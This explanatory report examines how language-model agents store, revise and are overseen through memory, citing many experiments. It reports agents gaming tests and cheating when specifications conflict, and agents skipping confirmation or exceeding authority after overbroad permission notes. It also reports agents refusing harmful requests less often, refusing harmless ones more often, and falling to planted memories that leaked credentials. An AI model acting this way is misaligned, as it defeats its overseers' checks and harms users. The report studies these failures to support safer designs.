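Memory cost little relative to its benefit. On the easiest support tasks, the fact store raised success from zero to 100% for an extra 20 cents per 1,000 sessions. In each area, the best alternative to the full record gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much benefit per extra dollar. These histories were only a few sessions long. Rereading a year of conversations before each task would cost far more, while the cost of looking up one current fact need not grow much.

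### How many instructions can a model follow?

A rule interpreter considers every rule on every cycle, but a language model can overlook some of its instructions, and this becomes more likely as their number grows. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Most errors were omissions, and with 150–200 words on the list, models were noticeably more likely to omit the later ones.

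That limit is much higher for newer models. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, describes a May 2026 repeat of the test in which current models included all 500 words. When the list had 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included about 99% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750.

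Including a word is an easy instruction to follow, however, and a score of 99% on 5,000 words still means about 50 omissions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a stricter measure, how often a short essay obeyed every rule at once. The rules covered things like length, paragraph count, the closing sentence, and words to use or avoid.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
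|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable on this measure. If a model follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, then:

probability of following all N rules = pᴺ

Claude Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules corresponds to a p of about 0.994. If p had stayed the same, the result with 40 rules would have been 77%. It was actually 24%, which corresponds to a p of about 0.965. On this simple model, Claude Sonnet 5 followed each rule less reliably as rules were added, in addition to having more chances to fail.

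One likely reason is that instructions interfere with each other. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that tension between instructions was an important cause of the decline, even with ten or fewer instructions. For example, a length limit and a list of required words can each be easy to satisfy alone but hard to satisfy together.

Real instructions are also more complicated than those in most of these tests. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that its benchmarks leave out if-then rules and multi-step procedures, which are common in lessons and skills. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions for agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, some of them conditional. The best model tested in *AGENTIF* fully satisfied fewer than 30% of these instructions, according to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Newer models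 probably do better, but success with long word lists doesn't show how much better.

### Retrieving only a few entries

Retrieval reduces the number of entries a model has to handle at once. If an agent has 1,000 entries and retrieves ten for each task, those ten form only 45 pairs that might conflict, compared with 499,500 in the whole store. But similarity search picks entries about the same subject, so those ten are much more likely than a random ten to include two versions of the same fact. In the refund tasks, for example, the agent usually received the right value, but often received a wrong one with it.

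A search is more likely to miss a necessary entry when a task depends on several. If a search has an independent 95% chance of finding each entry, it has only a 77% chance of finding all five that a task needs. In the customer support tests by Mishra and Mishra, success with similarity search fell from 90% on tasks that needed one fact to 30% on tasks that needed several. Missed entries can't be the whole explanation, because an agent with the full record also succeeded on only 60% of the tasks that needed several facts. In the other two areas tested, similarity search did well on such tasks.

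In Khatri's coding experiment, agents that opened notes when they needed them had no clear advantage over agents that loaded the whole instruction file. The comparison was imperfect because the notes for two of the three projects were 10 and 18 times as long as the original files.

Retrieval suits facts about particular subjects better than rules that apply to everything. A user's rule to write the day before the month in dates has little in common with a request to summarise last quarter's sales, so a similarity search may not find it. Loading such rules in every session avoids that problem, but then they compete with all the other standing instructions. Ordinary software can also check date formats after the agent has finished, without relying on the model's memory.

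## Can a language model maintain its own memory?

A language model can do much of a knowledge engineer's work. It can find related entries and contradictions, draft corrections and run tests, and the cost of this is falling fast. Having the model rewrite its memory repeatedly is riskier. In a 2026 experiment, a model that kept revising its own lessons later failed almost half of a set of puzzles it had solved without those lessons. Systems that make small, separate edits do better, but they still need an outside check on whether an entry is right, such as a test result or an expert's decision.

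### What models add

Expert systems needed exact rules because their interpreters only compared symbols. If one engineer wrote "pregnant" in a rule and another wrote "expecting", the program had two unrelated conditions. A language model treats the two words as equivalent, and it can recognize that a man can't be pregnant without being given a rule. Experts had to discard the impossible combinations that ONCOCIN's checker reported, and a language model could probably have discarded most of them.

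A model could also have helped prevent the missing fan by reading every rule about cabinets before drafting the new one. It could write down the reason for the change, which busy engineers tended to leave out.

Digital needed a permanent group and about a year of training before it could maintain XCON alone. Labour from a language model is much easier to obtain. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

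These estimates are for a different task than maintaining a memory, and they leave out the time people spend reviewing a model's changes. Suppose a correction takes $1 of model work and $5 of an expert's time. If the model's price falls 13-fold, its share drops to 8 cents, but the total only drops from $6 to $5.08. If people have to approve every change, cheaper models soon stop reducing the cost of maintenance by much.

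### Two systems that learn from experts

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, describe ARIA, an agent that screens customers for the payment service TikTok Pay. When a customer's details resemble those of someone on a watchlist, ARIA decides whether they are the same person. Rules and watchlists change, so it learns from the company's compliance experts as it works:

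1. ARIA makes a preliminary decision, then answers a set of questions about its own reasoning, such as what it has assumed and whether it knows the relevant rule.
2. If its confidence is only moderate or low, it asks an expert for the answer, the rule or an explanation.
3. It stores the reply as a dated entry and looks for older entries with a similar meaning.
4. A language model compares the new entry with each old one. If the new entry replaces an old one, ARIA marks the old one as superseded and links it to its replacement. If the new entry only casts doubt on the old one, ARIA marks it as potentially outdated.
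5. If it can't resolve a contradiction, for example between two experts' advice, it asks again.

Like CUPMEM and PACMI, ARIA keeps old entries but makes them less likely to influence its answers. It ranks entries by this score:

score = validity × recency × relevance

Validity is 1 for a valid entry, 0 for a superseded one, and a value in between for a potentially outdated one. Recency falls as time passes after someone confirms the entry or its status changes. The recency score helps when rules change often, but a correct rule that nobody has had reason to confirm will gradually drop in the ranking.

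The researchers tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in the order they had arrived, of which only 156 were true matches. The test used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards.

| Questions ARIA could ask | Matches it caught | Non-matches it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o without learning) | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| 50 | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 74.2% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 78.1% |
| 1,000 | 89.1% | 80.3% |
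| No limit (it asked 3,121) | 94.3% | 88.1% |

Marking outdated rules made a modest difference. Without this conflict resolution, and with a limit of 100 questions, ARIA caught five fewer matches and wrongly flagged about 345 more customers. Expert answers mattered more, but even with them ARIA wasn't reliable enough to work alone. With no limit on questions, it asked an average of one for every four cases, yet it still missed 9 of the 156 matches and wrongly flagged nearly 1,400 customers. It did take less than half a minute per case, compared with an expert's 12 minutes. As He and colleagues acknowledge, ARIA depends on experts who are available and accurate, and keeping a large store coherent over the long term is an unsolved problem.

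In September 2026, Meta described an agent that helps its staff with assessments in one area of compliance. The agent's knowledge is stored in more than 200 text files, some of which state the company's position on a question. Separate procedures, called recipes, give the steps of an assessment and contain no facts about the subject. Each knowledge file lists the files it depends on and the files that use it, much as a truth maintenance system records what each conclusion depends on.

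When an expert corrects the agent, a group of other agents turns the correction into an edit. In an invented example, the agent approves a product that keeps location data for 60 days, and an expert objects that the limit is 30.

1. Diagnosis: an agent checks whether the files already stated the limit. If they did, the recipe is at fault, because it didn't lead the agent to apply the limit. If they didn't, the knowledge has a gap. If experts disagree about the limit, people have to settle it.
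2. Drafting: agents write the smallest edit that would fix the fault and trace which other files it could affect. A separate agent looks for problems in the edit without seeing the reasons for it, and ordinary software checks for faults such as broken links.
3. Testing: the system reruns the original case, then a set of test questions, to see whether the edit has broken anything.
4. Approval: an expert reviews the edit. Once it takes effect, the case joins the test set.

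This design shares three features with the more successful ways of maintaining rule bases: small changes, a record of the case behind each one, and tests against past cases. Meta reports that in six weeks no correction made the test results worse, and that assessments that used to take days now take minutes. It doesn't give the number of corrections or the accuracy of the assessments. Six weeks is also a short trial, since XCON took years to become hard to change.

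Experts still supply the corrections, settle ambiguous questions and approve every edit. Meta expects each approval to take about 30 seconds. That is enough time to confirm that the edit matches what the expert meant, but probably not to work out how it interacts with 200 other files, so the tests have to catch any side effects.

### When lessons outrun their reviewers

Both of these systems learn from experts' answers and corrections, so their memories can't grow much faster than experts can respond. An agent that writes its own lessons has no such limit. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that upkeep was a problem in expert systems even when experts wrote the rules, and that agents make it worse by producing lessons faster than people can validate and reconcile them.

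Even a few agents can write more lessons than one person can review. If a company's agents write 200 lessons a day and each takes five minutes to review, one person can review 96 in eight hours. The backlog then grows by 104 a day, or 26,000 in a 250-day working year.

The company could use other agents as reviewers. Krentsel and colleagues say that extra reviewers catch ordinary mistakes but add no new evidence if they all work from the same documents. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The tests used predictable values, so the agent wrote a version that regenerated the values instead of storing them. This version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test.

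A capable reviewer might well have objected to that version, since such a program is meant to store values. Reviewers are less likely to catch a gap when the missing information is specific to one organisation. Krentsel and colleagues mention the question of whether deleted files should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. Better models will probably fill more of the common gaps themselves, but they can't deduce a decision that the organisation hasn't made or recorded.

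The researchers propose that each lesson should carry a record of why it exists and when it applies. In their example, a lesson doubles a timeout (the time a program waits for a reply before giving up) because a web service is slow. Someone should retire the lesson once the service is fast again, and nobody should copy it to a program that needs quick replies. The table uses invented details to show what the record might contain.

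| Part of the record | Timeout lesson |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The address service often takes longer than the five-second limit |
| Evidence | Logs of 40 failed requests, and of successful ones with a ten-second limit |
| Scope | Overnight reports only, not the checkout page |
| Owner | The team that runs the reports |
| Review trigger | The supplier updates or replaces the service |
| Tests | Requests succeed within ten seconds; a monthly trial shows whether five would now be enough |

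Without this record, a later agent would see only an instruction to wait ten seconds. It would be in the same position as an engineer looking at an XCON rule with no stated purpose.

A model can draft such a record in seconds, which removes one of the main obstacles to keeping reasons in a rule base. But if the model misdiagnoses the problem, the record will be wrong too. The system that wrote the false lamp rule had a full log of the run and still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

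Krentsel and colleagues would save reviewers' time by showing them only the lessons that are contested, go beyond the agents' authority or carry serious risk. If that were one lesson in ten, the reviewer in the earlier example would need 100 minutes a day instead of more than 16 hours. But someone or something still has to pick out those lessons, and an agent that misunderstands a lesson may also misjudge the lesson's risk.

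### The recursive maintenance problem

The criteria for choosing which lessons people see are also knowledge, and they can go out of date. Menzies calls this the recursive maintenance problem. Suppose engineers maintain a knowledge base, KB1, using a second one, KB2, which holds the tests and the rules for resolving conflicts. If KB2 is complex or subjective, it will need maintenance too. That may require a KB3, and so on.

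According to Menzies, a solution has to show that this series ends, for instance because KB2 is clearly smaller or less subjective than KB1. He found only one method that did so, ripple-down rules, whose procedure for adding exceptions is short and the same for every subject.

Parts of Meta's system pass this test. The program that looks for broken links doesn't have to change when the company's policies do, but the test set needs maintenance because it grows with each correction and a policy change can make some of its expected answers wrong.

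With an agent, much of KB2 is the language model's own judgement about what counts as a duplicate, a contradiction or a useful lesson. Developers have to write down far less than they did for earlier maintenance tools, but they can't correct the model's judgement line by line, and it goes out of date. A model trained before a company changed its chief executive might "correct" an accurate entry by putting the old name back.

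Menzies also warns against using a knowledge base to test itself. If an expert consults it to work out the right answers for its test set, the tests may repeat its mistakes. An agent runs the same risk if it accepts new lessons because they agree with its old ones. HT4 avoided the problem by checking theories against observations from outside the knowledge base.

### What repeated rewriting does to a memory

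Consolidation exposes agents to this risk because each rewrite builds on the one before. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a memory failed in a single step, which it calls context collapse. The system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has a model rewrite all its notes after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated jobs in everyday apps such as email. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no notes.

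Their own system, ACE, stores notes as separate items. After each run, one model works out what went well or badly, and another proposes a few new items. Ordinary code adds these to the store and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole set. On AppWorld's standard tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 53.3% without notes and 70.3% with ACE. When the researchers removed the small edits but kept the rest of the method, the model averaged 56.9%.

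*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes damage that built up more slowly than the drop from 18,282 tokens to 122, and was harder to notice. The experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it turn them into lessons. When it worked from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of revision. When it revised its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only about 53% after ten rounds.

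Some decline was likely, because the model may have solved a few of the 19 by luck the first time. A larger repeat of the test suggests that luck wasn't the main cause. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, the average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first and tenth rounds.

To find out which part of the process did the harm, the researchers limited what GPT-5.4 could do at each update.

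| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons | 43.2% |
| Saw old lessons but could only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, with no rewriting | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

These results support the ripple-down principle of leaving old entries unedited, although here deleting lessons helped. Showing the model its old lessons also did harm, probably because it carried their mistakes into the new ones. Even the lessons it wrote without seeing the old ones did worse than the original solutions, so the model lost some information the first time it summarised them.

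The lessons went wrong mainly because the model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to the few examples it had seen. In simulated household chores, lessons about putting objects away interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought something, and deleting that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

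Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let four newer models inspect, revise and delete their memories as they saw fit, over 400 steps.

| Model | Without memory | Best score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Measuring the decline from each model's best score, chosen afterwards, exaggerates it somewhat. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, gained almost nothing at its best and ended ten points below its score without memory.

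The cheapest model may be a poor choice for maintaining a memory. In the household tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote a set of lessons, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then kept updating it. The lessons became less useful to all three models that used them.

Keeping the original records does not fully solve the problem. These experiments favour old records more than many real jobs would, because the correct solution to a puzzle stays correct, while a customer's recorded address may go out of date. The records also grow without limit. The researchers expect agents to need some consolidation eventually, and recommend doing it selectively while keeping the evidence. Lessons can already work better than records. On AppWorld, versions of ACE beat every form of stored record with two of the four models tested, though stored records did better on the household tasks with all three models.

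### Checks that need outside evidence or authority

ACE's results depended heavily on whether it got feedback on its performance. On AppWorld, where running the agent's code showed what worked, ACE raised the average score over standard and harder tasks from 42.4% to 59.5% without the correct answers. FiNER, a test of labelling terms in financial documents, gives no such feedback. Accuracy there rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE updated its notes using the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it updated them without the answers. Similarly, the agents that stored their past outputs had gained most when a filter compared those outputs with known answers.

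A better model can make up for some of the missing feedback. GPT-5.1 improved slightly on FiNER without the answers, from 73.5% to 75.2%. Good feedback also makes occasional bad lessons less harmful. In another FiNER test, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a model give harmful advice at every fifth update, and ACE still reached 76.1%. ACE scored lower than the unaided model only when the advice was harmful at every update.

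The outside evidence can often come from software. For a customer-service agent's memory, the main checks might look like this:

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Do any entries contain broken links or lack a date? | Ordinary software |
| Do two entries repeat or contradict each other? | The model, by reading both |
| Does a lesson match the case it came from? | The model, if the system kept the full record |
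| Which of two delivery addresses is current? | The customer, or an up-to-date account record |
| Does a lesson about handling complaints still work? | Results from recent complaints, with and without the lesson |
| May the agent refund $1,000 without asking? | A manager with authority over refunds |

A model will make mistakes even on the checks it can do by itself, as the tests on stale entries showed. Better models should make fewer, but better reasoning can't supply a missing account record or give the agent permission to spend the company's money.

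The refund question resembles an example from Krentsel and colleagues, in which an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 receives its first request for $1,000 or more. Its memory may contain an accurate lesson that customers with damaged goods get their money back. But the past cases don't show whether the company wants the same rule for large sums, so the agent should ask. If nobody is available, Krentsel and colleagues would restrict it to actions it can undo, such as preparing the refund without sending the money.

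## Does a readable memory make an agent easier to oversee?

A readable memory makes an agent somewhat easier to oversee. An overseer can spot some bad entries by reading them, and can remove the whole memory to see how the agent behaves without it. But the text of an entry doesn't show whether the agent acted on it, and deleting an entry often leaves its content behind in summaries. In several experiments, agents became less safe after storing notes from harmless tasks.

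### What MYCIN could and couldn't explain

MYCIN's designers wanted doctors to be able to question its reasoning, and explicit rules made this possible. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weak defences against infection). When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help it decide whether the patient is immunosuppressed, and displays the rule that connects the two. Typing WHY again moves up a step in the reasoning. Immunosuppression bears on whether the patient has taken steroids, and steroids bear on which bacteria may be causing the meningitis. Afterwards the doctor can ask how MYCIN reached a conclusion, and it names the rule and the answer behind it.

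These explanations were accurate in that they displayed the rules MYCIN had run. Clancey discovered gaps in them when he used the same rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students.

One MYCIN rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but the knowledge base didn't include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when an infection threatens the child's life. MYCIN had no way to identify such exceptions, just as a student who has seen only the rule wouldn't.

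The rules also hid the program's strategy. One of them had five conditions: the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last is a clue to which bacteria are responsible. The first three made MYCIN settle the general diagnosis before the details, and the age condition stopped it from asking about a child's drinking. The rule didn't distinguish these purposes. MYCIN also tried rules by number, so it would ask about alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543) only because someone had entered the rules in that order.

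Clancey later reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separated strategy from medical knowledge. This took many hours of consultation with the original authors. MYCIN's overseers could therefore see exactly which rule had run without knowing whether it was a good one for the case.

With an agent, the position is partly reversed. A memory entry can give its reasons in plain language, but the agent has no equivalent of MYCIN's list of the rules it ran. An overseer might want to use the memory in four ways:

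- to read what the agent has stored
- to find out whether an entry influenced an action
- to correct an entry and predict what will change
- to trace who or what wrote an entry

### Reading what the agent has stored

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent carries notes from minor chores into serious tasks. A simulated user asked Claude models to do 20 low-stakes coding jobs, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The model finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions.

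The researchers then loaded these notes into new sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. In each task, asking the user or running a check would have prevented a harmful mistake. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this step in less than 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet skipped it in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. Notes from coding chores had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

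Anyone reading the notes could have caught many of these problems in advance. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which is much broader than permission to delete one file. On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. But these ratings did not consistently predict how often an agent acted unsafely.

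Liang and colleagues' definitions help explain why. Let sc(H) be the situations that the original conversation H justifies, and sc(m) the situations that the wording of the note m covers. When the agent wrongly acts on the note in a situation x outside sc(H), there are two possibilities:

- x ∈ sc(m): the note is too broad, and the agent follows it.
- x ∉ sc(m): the note doesn't cover the situation, but the agent applies it anyway.

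A reader can detect an overbroad note by comparing it with the conversation. But if the agent applies a carefully worded note too broadly, the reader will find no error in the text. This does happen. When the researchers gave the two models the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the models still acted unsafely in 10–60% of runs, although a transcript can't be broader than the conversation it records.

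The experiment shows how strongly a note can influence an agent. It doesn't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because the software loaded the note every time and the researchers deliberately chose tasks where it shouldn't apply.

### Finding out whether an entry influenced an action

Agents sometimes ignore entries in their memory, so finding a bad entry doesn't prove that it caused a bad action. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with agents' memories. They shuffled the steps in records of past tasks, replaced records with irrelevant ones, and swapped written lessons for meaningless symbols.

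Damaging the full records usually lowered the agents' success rates, but damaging the lessons often made little difference, even for ReasoningBank, whose agents had only lessons. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered success on all four sets of website tasks, but irrelevant text or strings of symbols in their place worked about as well as the real lessons. Part of the benefit therefore seems to have come from just having a block of text there. The researchers saw similar patterns with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. However, they mostly measured success, and a lesson can change how an agent does a task without changing whether it succeeds.

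The permission notes in *The Memory Trap* showed the opposite pattern, with larger effects than the full transcripts in all eight comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is probably because "just proceed" is a short, clear order that any model can follow, whereas many lessons are too vague to change what an agent does. An overseer who judges an entry's influence by reading it could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

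A more reliable test is to replay the task without the entry. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) restore the agent to its state just before an action, neutralise one entry, and run the original and altered versions to the end. If only the altered version avoids the harm, the entry was probably responsible. In one of their examples, an agent booking a flight retrieved five entries and leaked the user's credentials because of one that looked routine. Another entry looked suspicious but was harmless.

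Testing each entry takes one extra replay per action, so checking ten entries at each of 20 actions would take 200 replays, and more to allow for the agent's random variation. The test can also miss a cause when two entries give the same bad advice, because removing either one leaves the other in place. DriftGuard avoids replays during live use by training a separate model to predict their results. Pan and colleagues report that it identifies harmful entries accurately, but they tested it on attacks, and it might do less well with an agent's own overbroad notes.

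Testing the memory as a whole takes much less work, because it requires only one comparison, between the agent with its memory and the agent without it. This is an advantage of keeping knowledge outside the weights. In the permission experiment, the same two models almost always behaved safely once the notes were removed. DeChant (2025) accordingly proposes in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that people should be able to detach an agent's memories from the rest of the system.

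### Correcting an entry

Suppose a user tells an assistant a door code. The assistant stores the message and later writes a summary that includes the code. If the user then deletes the message, the code is still in the summary.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) reproduced this situation with invented secrets. After they deleted the original record, a single direct question got the secret out of the small model Qwen2.5 7B in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had gone through the same steps without receiving the secret never produced it, so guessing can't explain the result. The summary repeated the original text word for word, which made recovery easy. In another test, the memory held only the secret's three parts, in separate records, and the rule for combining them was public. Three small models still reconstructed the secret in 62–99% of cases, although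 a search of the memory for the complete secret would have found nothing.

Information also spreads within a single task. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record changed nothing, because its content was also in the agent's summary, plan and cached results. Replaying only the steps that depended on the record removed the content and used about a ninth as many tokens as starting again.

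The same problem affects corrections. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted or corrected source records in six existing memory systems, or changed the tools that the records described. Between 70% and 94% of the affected summaries, saved results and procedures remained available to the agent. Their own system, MemoRepair, works much like truth maintenance:

1. Follow the recorded links to find everything derived from the faulty entry.
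2. Withdraw all of it at once, so that the agent can't use it during the repair.
3. Rebuild what it can from sources that are still valid.
4. Test each rebuilt entry, and return it to use only if it passes and everything it depends on has passed too.

This left no affected entry in use. The design ensures this as long as the links are complete, as they were in the experiment. However, much of the derived memory was not restored. On one set of tasks, MemoRepair restored 45% of the entries it considered repairable after a correction and 22% after a deletion. On another set, it restored only 5% after a deletion, and attempting every possible repair would have restored little more.

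A summary may also combine the deleted record with others that are still valid. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that counts each summary's sources, so it can tell whether a summary rests entirely on the deleted record or has other support. Such research is still fairly rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found 112 that dealt with recovering from or removing unwanted information, but nearly all concerned a model's weights rather than its stored memory.

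Even a clean memory doesn't determine what an agent will do, because its behaviour also depends on its weights. A developer might delete a note that recommends an outdated programming library, but the model might still prefer that library because it was common in the training data. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) adds tools as a third influence. An agent that has forgotten a customer's old address may find it again by searching the customer's emails.

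### Tracing where an entry came from

Provenance matters partly because someone may plant a false memory. An agent may keep retrieving the entry in tasks long after it was planted. Reading the memory is a weak defence because a planted entry may look ordinary, as the flight-booking example shows. Controlling who can write to the memory and recording the source of every entry are more useful.

That record needs to identify both the writer of an entry and the source of its information. If an agent summarises a web page, the agent is the writer, but the summary deserves no more trust than the page. If the agent later merges the summary with a user's instruction, the new entry should list both sources. Otherwise, a stranger's claim could be trusted as if the user had made it.

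*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several schemes of this kind, including labels that record how much authority an entry has and gates that check an entry before the system stores it. A simpler measure is to keep company policy in a store that the agent can read but not change, and let the agent write its own notes elsewhere.

DeChant proposes that agents should never be able to edit their memories. This would preserve evidence of what an agent had done, but rule out most systems in which agents revise their own lessons. A possible compromise is to let the agent add and revise lessons while the original records stay fixed.

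Provenance offers less protection against an agent's honest mistakes. In the permission experiment, a genuine user made a reasonable request and the model wrote the note itself, so a filter for malicious content would not have flagged it.

### Safety as memory accumulates

In 2025, Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for agents that become less safe as they improve themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder 480B worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies from them. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

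The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became unsafe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for an unreasonable refund and learned the lesson about refunds described earlier. This was a single run with few test requests, but it suggests that an overseer who samples entries occasionally could miss the one behind such a change.

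The experiment with harmful code did not show whether the agent changed because of the strategies' content or just because its context was longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

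| Model | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer context alone had little effect, so most of the increase came from the content of the experience. In a related experiment with a fixed memory, all seven models tested became less safe on all three benchmarks.

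The researchers say agents became less safe because records of completed tasks show them how to act but seldom when to refuse. But some of the change came from greater competence. In the household tasks they inspected where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, memory had mainly helped it produce correctly formatted actions in 18–39% of cases, depending on the model. Those agents had previously seemed safe partly because they couldn't complete the task.

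Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests more often. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Newer models have the problem too, to varying degrees. Liang and colleagues also had agents write notes while repairing software tests that really were out of date. They then gave the agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so the agents could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but hardly affected Claude Fable 5. In another experiment, some users described being hurt by uncritical feedback and asked for rigour. With notes from those conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 reported non-existent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up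 from about 1%.

### Tested and proposed practices

Researchers have tested some safeguards directly. Others are in use or seem sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how much they help.

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Link each lesson to the run it came from | Tested by Lee and colleagues; fewer failures on tasks the agent could already do |
| Withdraw and rebuild whatever depends on a deleted or corrected entry | Tested with complete records of dependencies |
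| Tell the agent that memories are references, not rules | Tested; restores only part of the lost safety |
| Compare the agent's results with and without an entry | Tested; costly for individual entries |
| Rerun past cases after every edit | Meta uses it for an agent's knowledge files; benefit not measured separately |
| Have a person review consequential entries | Meta has experts approve every edit; benefit not measured separately |
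| Keep every version of an entry | Available in some products; effect on oversight not measured |
| Prevent agents from editing their own memories | Proposed by DeChant |

Links to source runs seem to help most after something has gone wrong. When Lee and colleagues' agent opened a past run because of a failed action or a doubt about a lesson, it outscored an agent with the lessons alone by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. A dangerous permission in the agent's notes may not prompt such a check, because every step can succeed until money reaches the wrong account. Ordinary software can require a person's approval for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, whatever the notes contain.

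Regression tests, which rerun known cases after a change, need to include tasks unlike the one that produced the entry. A note about skipping confirmation works for deleting old files, but the tests should also include a change to a supplier's bank details, where the agent should stop and ask. They should include harmless requests too, since an edit that makes the agent more cautious may lead it to refuse them.

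Version history lets an overseer see when a bad entry appeared and restore the previous version. But the agent may have already copied the bad content into other notes, so the overseer also needs to know which ones. Restoring the entry won't undo anything the agent did because of the bad version.
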